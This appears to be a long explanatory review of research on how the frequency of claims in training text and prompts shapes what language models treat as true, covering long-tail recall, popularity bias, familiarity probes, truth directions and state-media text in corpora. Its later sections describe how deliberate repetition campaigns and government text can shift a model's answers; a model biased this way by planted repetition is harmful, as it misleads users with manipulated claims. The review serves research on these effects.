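A model may fail to learn a fact that appears in only one passage, even if no other passage contradicts it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents in training corpora that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

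Questions about rare facts might be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for some of the questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them, but hardly changed it on questions that had few. This suggests that the documents themselves had raised the model's accuracy.

When a question's subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned either one alone did not predict accuracy, so entity frequency was not enough to explain the results. For example, a model can be trained on many documents about Dante without learning where he was born. Co-occurrence is also a loose measure of how often a claim was written. In a sample of 300 documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, only 33% contained enough information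 to answer the question.

The same facts seem to be rare in corpora that were filtered differently. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, including Wikipedia and several collections of web pages. The correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) used Wikipedia page views as an easier-to-obtain measure of how often people write about something. On the 4,000 least popular of its 14,000 questions, three models were right between 15% and 19% of the time, although the strongest, a version of GPT-3, was right 35% of the time overall. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. When models hadn't learned an answer, they often gave the most common one for that type of question, such as "red" for the colour of something, instead of one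 based on evidence about the particular case.

Models have become much more capable since then, but the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) concludes that failures on rare facts persist. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) came closer to measuring claim frequency. They searched the 97 million documents used to train a family of small open models called nanochat, and used another language model to check whether each passage containing the answer actually answered the question. Models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions answered in more than 50 documents as on those answered in one to five. Models with 561 million parameters got almost everything wrong, however often the answer had appeared, so they may have been too small to store the facts.

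Giving a model the relevant passage along with the question reduced its dependence on frequency. One of the larger nanochat models went from 25% to 50% accuracy on questions from Google searches. But even with the passage, the models did better when the answer had been common in the training text.

These studies show that models know more about facts that people write about often. However, none of them counts the documents that support a wrong answer, and a fact stated correctly on 50 pages could be stated incorrectly on none or on 200. The studies therefore do not show which of two competing claims a model will repeat. Krestnikov's experiment is better evidence on that question, although its subject matter is much further from ordinary knowledge.

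### Which names do models treat as popular?

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared how often names appear in a corpus with language models' judgments of how popular the things named are. They used OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish all the training text, and indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens of it. They drew 5,000 each of people, places, organisations, works of art and products from Wikidata, a public database. They counted how often each one's name and unambiguous aliases appeared in the text, and kept the 200 rarest and 200 most common of each type, 2,000 in all.

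Mozafari and colleagues then collected Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to December 2024 and asked two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, to judge popularity. In one method, a model gave each name a score from 0 to 1,000. In the other, it chose the more popular of two names, and they combined these choices into a ranking. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with the number of mentions in the corpus, averaged over the five types. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree completely.

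| Compared with mentions in the corpus | All 400 of a type | 200 rarest | 200 most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Smaller model, scores | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Smaller model, pairs | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Larger model, scores | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Larger model, pairs | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The choice of names inflates the figures in the first column. Leaving out the 4,600 names in the middle of each type makes it easy to tell the common names from the rare ones. If every common name ranked above every rare one and the order within each group were random, the correlation over all 400 would still be 0.75.

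The correlations within the groups are a harder test, because names with similar counts are hard to rank. A representative sample would probably give values in between. Among the rarest names, page views are almost unrelated to mentions, and for places the correlation is slightly negative (−0.02). The models' judgements correlate more strongly with mentions, but 0.31 is still weak.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow the corpus more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. This may be true, but they compared every measure with the corpus and never compared the models' judgements with page views. In their figures, the larger model's choices between pairs agree with the corpus slightly better than page views do. The smaller model's judgements agree with the corpus slightly less well than page views do when all the names are included.

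Popularity, like the population of cities, is also unusually easy to infer from mentions. People write more about popular things, so a count of mentions is close to a direct measure of popularity. The study measures entity frequency, so it provides little evidence about whether models treat the claims that appear most often in their training data as true.

### When the wrong answers are more famous

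Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested whether models choose popular wrong answers over less popular right ones. They turned 12,210 questions into multiple-choice items with one right answer and three wrong ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers measured popularity by Wikipedia page views. In the baseline version, they picked three wrong answers at random. In the main test, they picked the three most popular, all more popular than the right answer. In a control version, they picked wrong answers less popular than the right one where possible.

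Abdallah and colleagues tested 22 open models and measured the correlation between whether an answer was right and how popular the chosen option was. It averaged −0.29 in the baseline, −0.88 in the main test and +0.19 in the control. They see these results as evidence that models systematically prefer popular answers. But in the main test every wrong option is more popular than the right one, so even a model that picked at random would show a clearly negative correlation.

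Accuracy is a better measure of whether popular wrong answers mislead models. The table gives results for 874 questions that require combining several facts.

| Model | Random wrong options | More popular wrong options | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | −0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | +1.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | +4.3 |
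| o1-mini | 70.1% | 64.5% | −5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | −6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | −7.4 |

DeepSeek-V2-Lite answered almost the same number of questions correctly in both versions, yet its correlation went from −0.23 to −0.89. Average accuracy over all 22 open models and all the questions rose slightly, from 42.5% to 43.8%.

Popularity could have an effect even where accuracy didn't change. Abdallah and colleagues point out that a world-famous name may have little to do with the question and so be easy to rule out, which could offset any attraction it has. The commercial models in the last three rows lost between 5.6 and 7.4 points, which is better evidence that popular wrong answers can mislead. Newer models have since replaced all three. Abdallah and colleagues also scored the commercial models by the letter they wrote, but scored the open models by the probabilities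 of the four letters.

Abdallah and colleagues also tried to rule out the possibility that the models simply didn't know the answers. They first asked five of the open models the questions without any options, then repeated the questions the models had answered correctly, this time with the options from the main test. The models then chose the right answer only 52% of the time. Seeing options evidently led them away from answers they had been able to give, but there is no comparison with random options on the same questions, so the popularity of the options may not be the cause.

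They also report that 29% of the mistakes in the main test were on questions that the same model got right in the control. But a model that guessed at random in both tests would get 25% of its main-test mistakes right in the control, so 29% is only slightly above chance.

In a further version, the right answer was "None of the above", and the wrong answers were one very popular name and two obscure ones. The models chose the popular name 34% of the time, the right answer 11% of the time, and the two obscure names the remaining 55%, or about 27% each. As a rough estimate, then, the popular name was only moderately more attractive than an obscure one. Abdallah and colleagues propose a correction that lowers the probabilities of popular options, but the size of the bias it should correct is still unclear.

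### Repetition inside a prompt

A prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, can also repeat a claim. This repetition does not change the model's parameters, so any effect comes from how the model processes the prompt. Repetition in a prompt therefore resembles the laboratory experiments on people more closely than repetition in a training corpus does.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, organisation or other thing, such as a person's nationality. When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user, the models tended to favour the agency. The researchers then added support for the social media version in three ways and measured how far the probabilities moved towards it on average.

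| Support for the social media version | Average shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One user's table, printed twice | 30 |
| Two users' tables, printed separately | 34 |
| One table with both users' names on it | 6 |

Printing the social media table twice made all 13 models favour it, even when both copies came from the same user. When the table appeared once with a second user's name added, the models mostly still favoured the agency's version. This is close to the opposite of how repetition should count as evidence, since only a second independent user adds any.

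Telling the models to consider the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't restore their original preferences. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so a chatbot that works through the evidence first might do better.

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, adapted Hasher and colleagues' experiment for four models. Each model played a social media user and read five news feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. Bouleimen and colleagues used 100 statements and collected 336,000 ratings.

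The researchers asked the models to rate statements for truth, importance, interest and sentiment. They included the last three because repetition can make people like something more (the mere exposure effect) without making them believe it. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
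| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Gemma's truth ratings rose more with repetition than its other ratings, so Bouleimen and colleagues count it as the only clear case of an illusory truth effect. Qwen's truth ratings rose just as much, but its importance ratings rose even more, which looks like a mere exposure effect. Llama rated repeated statements very slightly higher on truth and lower on everything else. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change reliably, and it rated repeated statements as less interesting.

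Gemma's and Qwen's ratings rose by about one point, roughly twice the rise in the 1977 experiment, which used the same scale. But the students met each repeated statement three times over four weeks, while the models received all five repetitions at once. Gemma's ratings rose most for the statements it had initially rated least plausible. According to the fitted line, repetition would raise a rating of 2 to about 3.6 but barely change a rating of 6.

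The experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from that of a single exposure, because the models never rated the posts they had seen only once. They could also comment on or share the repeated post, so their ratings may partly reflect their own earlier replies. The rest of the feed also affected the ratings, with differences between feeds accounting for 25% of the variation, about as much as differences between the statements.

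## Does a model's familiarity with a statement separate true from false?

In the experiments on repetition within a prompt, models gave their judgements as ratings or letters. Researchers can also look for familiarity inside a model, because they can read every number it computes while processing a sentence. If some of these numbers vary with how familiar a name or statement is, that signal, like a person's feeling of ease, might be stronger for true statements than for false ones, or only stronger for whatever appeared often in the training corpus.

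### How a probe reads familiarity

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token by a list of numbers called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, each with 4,096 activations per token. A *probe* is a separate program that predicts some property of the text from these activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability. The weights define a direction, and moving the activations in that direction raises the total. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to answer.

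Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, trained probes on four Polish models to recognise familiar names. The names were of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each group had 42 famous names (such as the footballer Robert Lewandowski), 42 real but obscure ones, and 42 invented ones that looked Polish. Brzezinka asked each model questions such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" and recorded its activations before it began to answer.

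Probes are usually scored by AUROC, which here is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen famous name above a randomly chosen invented one. A score of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and near 0 means the probe ranks almost every pair the wrong way. The familiarity probes scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Picking the best of many layers can produce a good score by luck, so Brzezinka repeated the procedure with shuffled labels. The best layer then scored below about 0.74 in 95% of the runs. A simpler measure, based on how concentrated the activations were, separated famous names from real but obscure ones with an AUROC of at least 0.96, so the result doesn't depend on invented names looking odd.

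The models' answers were much less accurate than these scores might suggest. Each model answered five times about each of the 42 famous athletes. From smallest to largest, the four models got all five answers right for 0, 2, 10 and 19 athletes. Some answers failed this strict standard because they were cut short, and a more lenient standard gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. Even the smallest model had a nearly perfect internal signal that the names were familiar, but it could write little about the athletes without adding false details.

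### Familiarity as a measure of exposure

Famous and invented names are extreme cases, so Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested 1,200 real Polish names across ten levels of Wikipedia page views. Brzezinka trained the probe to separate the names in the top three levels from invented ones, then used it to score the familiarity of all the real names. These scores correlated with page views at 0.35 to 0.57 in the Bielik models, which were trained on a lot of Polish text, but at no more than 0.11 in the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, which did not specialise in Polish.

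The best evidence that exposure causes this difference comes from comparing models before and after further training on Polish text. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.36 in a version of Llama and from 0.10 to 0.28 in a version of Mistral. The names and their page views were the same both times, so the increase reflects the added training text.

Familiarity does partly predict whether a model will answer correctly. The largest Bielik model was right 6% of the time about the names with the fewest page views and 68% of the time about those with the most. The probe also separated the names the model mostly got right from those it mostly got wrong, with an AUROC of 0.76. Familiarity still helped predict errors after Brzezinka controlled for page views and the type of name, so it was more than a proxy for popularity.

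But this signal concerns the subject of a question, not a claim about it. The probe gives one score at the end of the question, before the model has chosen an answer, so right and wrong answers to the same question would get the same score. The score can indicate which questions a model is likely to get wrong, but not which of two competing claims about Lewandowski is true.

### Known-entity features and refusal

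Models seem to use familiarity to decide whether to answer. Ferrando and colleagues, whose work Brzezinka summarises, studied Gemma 2 with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many components called features. They found features that responded to known names and others that responded to unknown ones. Changing these features changed how often the model refused to answer.

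Brzezinka got a similar result in Gemma-4-12B by shifting its activations along a familiarity direction. The model normally refused 24% of questions about famous athletes and 73% about obscure or invented ones. Shifting the activations towards "unfamiliar" made it refuse every question about the famous athletes. Shifting them towards "familiar" made it answer every question about the obscure or invented ones, with fluent, made-up biographies. Random directions of the same strength produced garbled text instead of refusals. This is strong evidence that the direction can control refusal, though it comes from one model and one group of names. Brzezinka also changed the activations throughout the answer, not only at the question.

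The made-up biographies show the danger of such a mechanism. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research proposing that a model declines to answer by default and that recognising a name suppresses this response. If so, a model may answer when it recognises a name but hasn't learned the relevant fact. The 2026 paper also broke down a small model's activations into features and found some for the wording of refusals, such as apologies and polite phrases, but none that marked an answer as made up.

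Refusal also depends on more than familiarity. Gemma-4-12B refused over half of the questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities. The other three models in this comparison never refused, although all of them had a familiarity signal.

### Errors that look like recall

A model can also give a wrong answer because it has learned a lot about the subject. Barack Obama's name often appears near Chicago, so a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call this kind of error an associated hallucination. In an unassociated hallucination, the model has no strong association between the subject and its answer, as when it guesses "Portland" as the birthplace of a woman it has learned nothing about.

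Cheang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 unfinished sentences about facts from Wikidata, and it completed 3,506 correctly. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. An error counted as associated if blocking changed the predictions more than it did on average for correct answers. There were 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others. The table shows how the answers varied with the subject's Wikipedia page views.

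| Subject's popularity | Correct | Errors from real associations | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Popular subjects therefore produce more correct answers, but also more errors that look like knowledge because they come from real associations. These made up about 1% of all errors for the least popular subjects and 29% for the most popular.

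Inside the model, these errors are produced in much the same way as correct recall. The early layers build up information about the subject, the middle layers carry it to the end of the sentence, and the last layers turn it into an answer. For Obama, this process can produce Chicago as well as Honolulu, because the model has learned to connect him with both. The answer has a high probability in either case. When the model has learned little about the subject, less information flows from the name, and the probability is spread over many possible answers.

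As a result, methods that detect guesses do poorly on these errors. The table shows how well each signal separated errors from correct answers in Llama-3-8B.

| Signal | AUROC, errors from real associations | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the end of the sentence to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
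| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Part of this contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed an error as associated only if it depended on the subject more than the average correct answer did, so these errors were bound to resemble correct recall to some extent. They acknowledge this for the flow of information from the subject's name, but point out that changing other parts of the model gave the same pattern.

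The counts also give a rough estimate of how informative the recall signal is. Suppose half of the correct answers depended on the subject strongly enough to pass the threshold. Then 1,753 correct answers and 1,406 errors would have passed it, so about 55% of the answers above the threshold would be right, compared with 19% of the rest. The likelihood ratio would be about 3. Strong recall is therefore evidence that an answer is true, but nearly half of the answers that show it could be wrong.

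Training a model to refuse has the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse on examples of unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that had led to such errors only to 33%.

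### True, false, fictional and invented statements

The studies of names do not show how familiar whole statements are. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared true, false, fictional and invented statements. A true statement might place the city of Surat in India, and a false one might place Palembang in the Dominican Republic. A fictional statement places Bikini Bottom, from a well-known cartoon, in the Pacific Ocean. An invented statement places "Norminsk" in "Jamoates", two names that a program generated and the researchers checked against databases and the web. The researchers also built similar sets about medical treatments and the meanings of words.

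They estimated familiarity as the average probability a model assigned to the tokens in the important terms, such as the names of places. The table gives the results for one version of Gemma-2-9B.

| Subject | True | False | Fictional | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.181 | 0.187 | 0.172 | 0.019 |
| Medical treatments | 0.320 | 0.309 | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| Word meanings | 0.083 | 0.079 | 0.034 | 0.003 |

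False statements about cities scored slightly higher than true ones in this model. Across all 21 models that Dies and colleagues tested, true statements about cities averaged 0.219 and false ones averaged 0.214. By this measure, familiarity separates real names from invented ones very well but hardly separates true statements from false ones.

However, the averages are nearly equal partly because of how the statements are worded. About half of the statements in each set contain the word "not", so the true set includes statements like "Paris is not located in Australia" and the false set includes statements like "Paris is not located in France". Suppose a model ignored the word "not" and gave a probability of 0.35 to the country where a city is and 0.05 to any other. Both sets would then average 0.20, even though the model connected every city with the right country. The table is good evidence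 that this average can't serve as a test of truth, but it doesn't show that the models failed to learn where the cities are.

In their main experiment, Dies and colleagues counted how many true statements a model stopped labelling as true after reading 100 other statements of one type. The model labelled each statement true, false or neither, both before and after the reading. After invented statements about cities, the median model changed its label for just over half of the true statements it had previously labelled true. After fictional ones, it changed 27%. For word meanings, the figures were between 49% and 67% after invented statements and 34% after fictional ones.

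Unfamiliar text therefore seems to disturb a model's judgements more than familiar fiction does. This may be because a model that has just read 100 sentences about places that don't exist treats the next sentence as made up too. Answering "neither true nor false" counted as abandoning a statement, so these changes may reflect how the model interpreted the task rather than what it had learned about the world.

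The researchers also retrained a probe on the models' activations with the fictional or invented statements relabelled as true, and checked which true statements it no longer classified as true. Far fewer changed, with median rates below 2% for cities and below 8% for word meanings. For cities, the order was reversed. Across all the models, relabelling the fictional statements changed the classification of 271 true statements, compared with 97 and 112 for two sets of invented ones. The link between familiarity and stability is therefore much clearer in the models' answers than in their activations.

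The true statements that models abandoned tended to involve rare words, technical terms or ambiguous names, such as that of Lima, Ohio. This suggests that models more readily abandon a true statement when it is about something unfamiliar. But Dies and colleagues found these patterns by having a language model describe groups of similar statements, and present them as exploratory.

### Is there a separate signal for truth?

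Other researchers have found directions in models' activations that appear to track truth. The most obvious alternative explanation is that these directions only track how probable a text is, since true statements are often more probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used negated statements to separate truth from probability. For sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it was 0.85. When they added "not", the correlation was −0.63, because the model still assigned the highest probability to "France" as the ending. For negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words, the correlation was −0.89.

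Marks and Tegmark then trained probes to recognise probable text, using passages that made no factual claim and ended in a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance at telling true from false when true statements tended to be less probable than false ones. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised much better. In the larger models, probes trained on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" classified over 95% of the Spanish statements correctly.

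In a second experiment, they changed the activations along these directions, which often made a model label false statements as true and true ones as false. But a direction based on probable text also changed the answers considerably, so this experiment separates truth from probability less clearly than the first.

Later tests mostly support the finding but show that it is narrow. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the published probes with a program that used only the wording of the statements. When both were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on statements about Spanish words, the program was right 49% of the time and the probes 97%. But when the probes were trained only on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, the probe for the 13-billion-parameter model was right 7% of the time and the one for the 70-billion-parameter model 55%. The smaller model's probe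 had evidently learned something that reversed when the comparison did.

The result also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for simple statements about cities and tested them on negated statements. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes scored the false statement higher in almost every pair of true and false statements, with an AUROC near 0. In the middle layers, they worked well. Plausibly, the early layers detect that Paris goes with France, and the middle layers combine this with the word "not". If so, something like familiarity is part of the truth signal. The probes generalised poorly to statements that required counting or several steps of arithmetic, so the signal is reliable mainly for facts that a model can recall.

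Even for such facts, the signal depends on familiar wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements by adding typing errors, changing the word order and translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each altered set, so poor results could not be blamed on probes that had learned only the original wording. True and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less probable. Translation made them even harder to separate without making the text measurably less probable, so probability alone can't explain the results. Subjects that seemed well represented in the training text, such as US history, were not always the most robust to these changes.

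Log-probability is also worse than the model's activations at separating correct from incorrect answers. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), a direction based on only 50 general questions separated them with an AUROC of 0.69, substantially better than log-probability. That score is modest, but together with the results on negated statements, it makes it unlikely that truth directions merely measure how probable a sentence is.

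### Truth or what most texts say?

A harder objection is that these directions track what people commonly believe. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they couldn't separate truth from common belief because they used simple, uncontroversial statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concludes that truth probes probably capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs, because models learn by imitating human text.

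*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) explains how predicting text could produce such a direction. The researchers created artificial data in which each subject had one correct attribute and a small share of the examples contained random errors. Each example made two statements, and if the first was false, the second tended to be false too. A model can therefore predict the second statement better if it represents whether the first was true. False statements may also occur together in real text, since some writers are more careful than others. But in the artificial data, the correct attribute was also by far the most common one, so the model could learn to represent truth by learning which attribute appeared most often with each subject.

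Training on false text gives more direct evidence for the objection. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested models that had learned false claims through further training, using standard truth probes trained on ordinary true and false statements. Many of the claims resembled known truths more than known falsehoods on these probes, even though they were false.

Some evidence points the other way. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) looked at falsehoods that people once believed. The direction that separated them from other falsehoods was almost unrelated to the truth direction, so the model represents having once been believed differently from being true. But modern writers mostly describe such beliefs as mistaken, so a signal based on what most current texts assert would also classify them as false.

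Haller and colleagues also tested their probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and the probes separated true from false answers well above chance. This is a better test, because a popular myth may be more familiar than its correction. However, the researchers trained the probes on answers of the same kind, and many web pages correct well-known myths, so the corrections may be familiar too. Settling the question would require false claims that most of a model's training text asserts, and a count of how often that text states the correct version. If a probe trained on other subjects still ranked the rarer, correct claim higher, that would be good evidence of a signal for truth beyond exposure.

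## What happens when someone repeats a claim on purpose?

The case for trusting repetition depends on people usually stating a claim because they have some reason to think it is true. A publisher that wants others to believe a claim may repeat it without such a reason. The number of mentions then reflects the publisher's goals and budget.

Suppose 14 writers independently research where the nineteenth-century chemist was born, and ten name Lyon while four name Dijon. A museum in Dijon would get more visitors if he came from there, so it pays for 50 web pages that say he did. Dijon now leads by 54 mentions to ten. But the museum would have paid for the same pages if he had been born in Lyon, so the pages have a likelihood ratio of 1. Lyon still leads by six independent mentions, and with the earlier factor of 6 for each, the odds are still 46,656 to 1 in its favour.

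How strongly a campaign supports a claim depends on how much more likely the publisher would be to run it if the claim were true than if it were false. If the museum would be twice as likely to pay for its 50 pages if the chemist really came from Dijon, those pages together double the odds that the chemist did. 5,000 pages would also only double the odds. Deliberate repetition can still be strong evidence, as when a health ministry repeatedly publishes its vaccination schedule, because the ministry would hardly ever publish the wrong one.

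Some publishers can also remove text. If a censor deleted the ten pages that name Lyon, a reader would find four pages for Dijon and none for anywhere else. The odds for Dijon over Lyon would then seem to be 1,296 to 1 by the same formula.

Campaigns have the most effect on subjects that few other people write about. Seven extra pages would put Dijon ahead in this example, but the museum would need 6,001 extra pages if 10,000 independent pages named Lyon and 4,000 named Dijon. A *data void* is a subject with so little reliable text that a few pages can dominate.

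### Government text in a Chinese corpus

Governments can repeat a claim far more often than a museum can. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of whether government control of the media affects the output of language models. The first five concern China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department writes scripts for newspapers to print.

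They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that follow such scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that share many five-word sequences with these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the leader or institution. Documents about football and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

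Waight and colleagues report that documents matching state text are about 41 times as common as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it includes state text wherever it appears but Wikipedia text only from Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for Wikipedia text in the same way, state text was 12 times as common.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from sites known to belong to governments or news organisations. Someone who saw the same claim on several of the other sites would have little reason to suspect that it came from one office. The makers of CulturaX had already removed duplicates, so deduplication doesn't reliably eliminate this kind of repetition.

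OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the second study looked for signs that their models had learned from the state text. Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 typical 20-word phrases from that text and gave five models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as high a rate as for phrases common elsewhere on the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models were trained on the state text, but a model can reproduce a phrase without that phrase affecting its answers to other questions.

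### State media in other languages

Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found 118 million articles in 114 languages from state media sites in FineWeb, a large collection of web text for training models. Their definition of state media includes broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, so they also recorded which outlets a government controls.

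State media made up 0.36% of the English text in 2013, peaked at 0.6% in 2017 and fell to 0.19% in 2025. They are much more common in some languages with less text online, as the table shows. The last column is the product of the first two and estimates the share of a language's text that comes from controlled outlets.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
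|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

All of the state media in Norwegian Nynorsk and Māori comes from independent public broadcasters, so a high share of state media does not always mean a high share of government messaging.

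The figure for Chinese is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. The two teams used different corpora, but most of the gap probably comes from what they counted. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues also found the text after it had spread to other sites. Counting only the outlets' own pages can therefore miss most of the text that a government has put into circulation.

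The share of English state-media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute this to two changes. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent outlets stayed level. In 2024, independent publishers began to block the programs that collect web pages, and the number of their pages fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less.

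The rise is smaller as a share of all English text. Controlled outlets supplied about 0.14% of pages in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025. The main change is that much of the competing text from independent public broadcasters disappeared. This didn't require any government to publish more, because the makeup of a corpus also depends on which outlets make their text freely available. Many independent newspapers charge readers and object to AI companies using their work, while state outlets are usually free.

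The result also depends on how outlets are classified. Li and colleagues applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every earlier year, so the US government's foreign broadcasters, including Voice of America, count as controlled throughout because of a change in 2025. With the 2022 classification, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

### Does this text change what models say?

In their third study, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news on the same topics from state-controlled papers, and a third on ordinary web pages. They asked each version 144 questions about Chinese politics and had GPT-4o judge whether its answer was more favourable to the government than the original model's. If the training made no difference, the new version's answer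 would be judged more favourable 50% of the time.

The model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese after 6,400 scripted articles. The other two sets of documents also made its answers more favourable, but by less. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. After 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democracy.

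The comparison with unscripted news shows that the effect is not just a result of training on more Chinese news. But the 6,400 articles may have had an unusually large influence on this model. Llama 2 had been trained on very little Chinese text, so there was little to offset the new articles. They also came last, and later text tends to affect a model more. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training, although they got similar results with Llama 3.1.

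Training on the Chinese articles affected answers in Chinese more than answers in other languages. If commercial models had learned from similar text, their answers about the Chinese government should therefore be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them couldn't tell which language each was originally in. The assistants chose the answer originally given in Chinese as more favourable 75% of the time. For questions not about China, they chose it 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

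With AI models as judges, the figures for questions about China ranged from 69% for Claude Sonnet to 88% for Claude Opus. The pattern was the same in the fifth study, which used real questions, mostly from records of ChatGPT conversations.

People who write in Chinese might think better of China's government than people who write in English, even without state control, and this could also explain a difference between the languages. In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues therefore compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. They asked models about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English, using 4,941 questions in all. Where the press was less free, models answered more favourably in the national language than in English. Where the press was freest, answers in the national language were similar to those in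 English or slightly less favourable.

This makes it less likely that the result for China is due to something peculiar to the Chinese language. It can't show that media control is the cause, because countries with a free press also differ from others in wealth, education and much else. Waight and colleagues say that no single study settles the matter, and they base their case on all the studies together. Only the further-training experiment changes the text and measures the effect.

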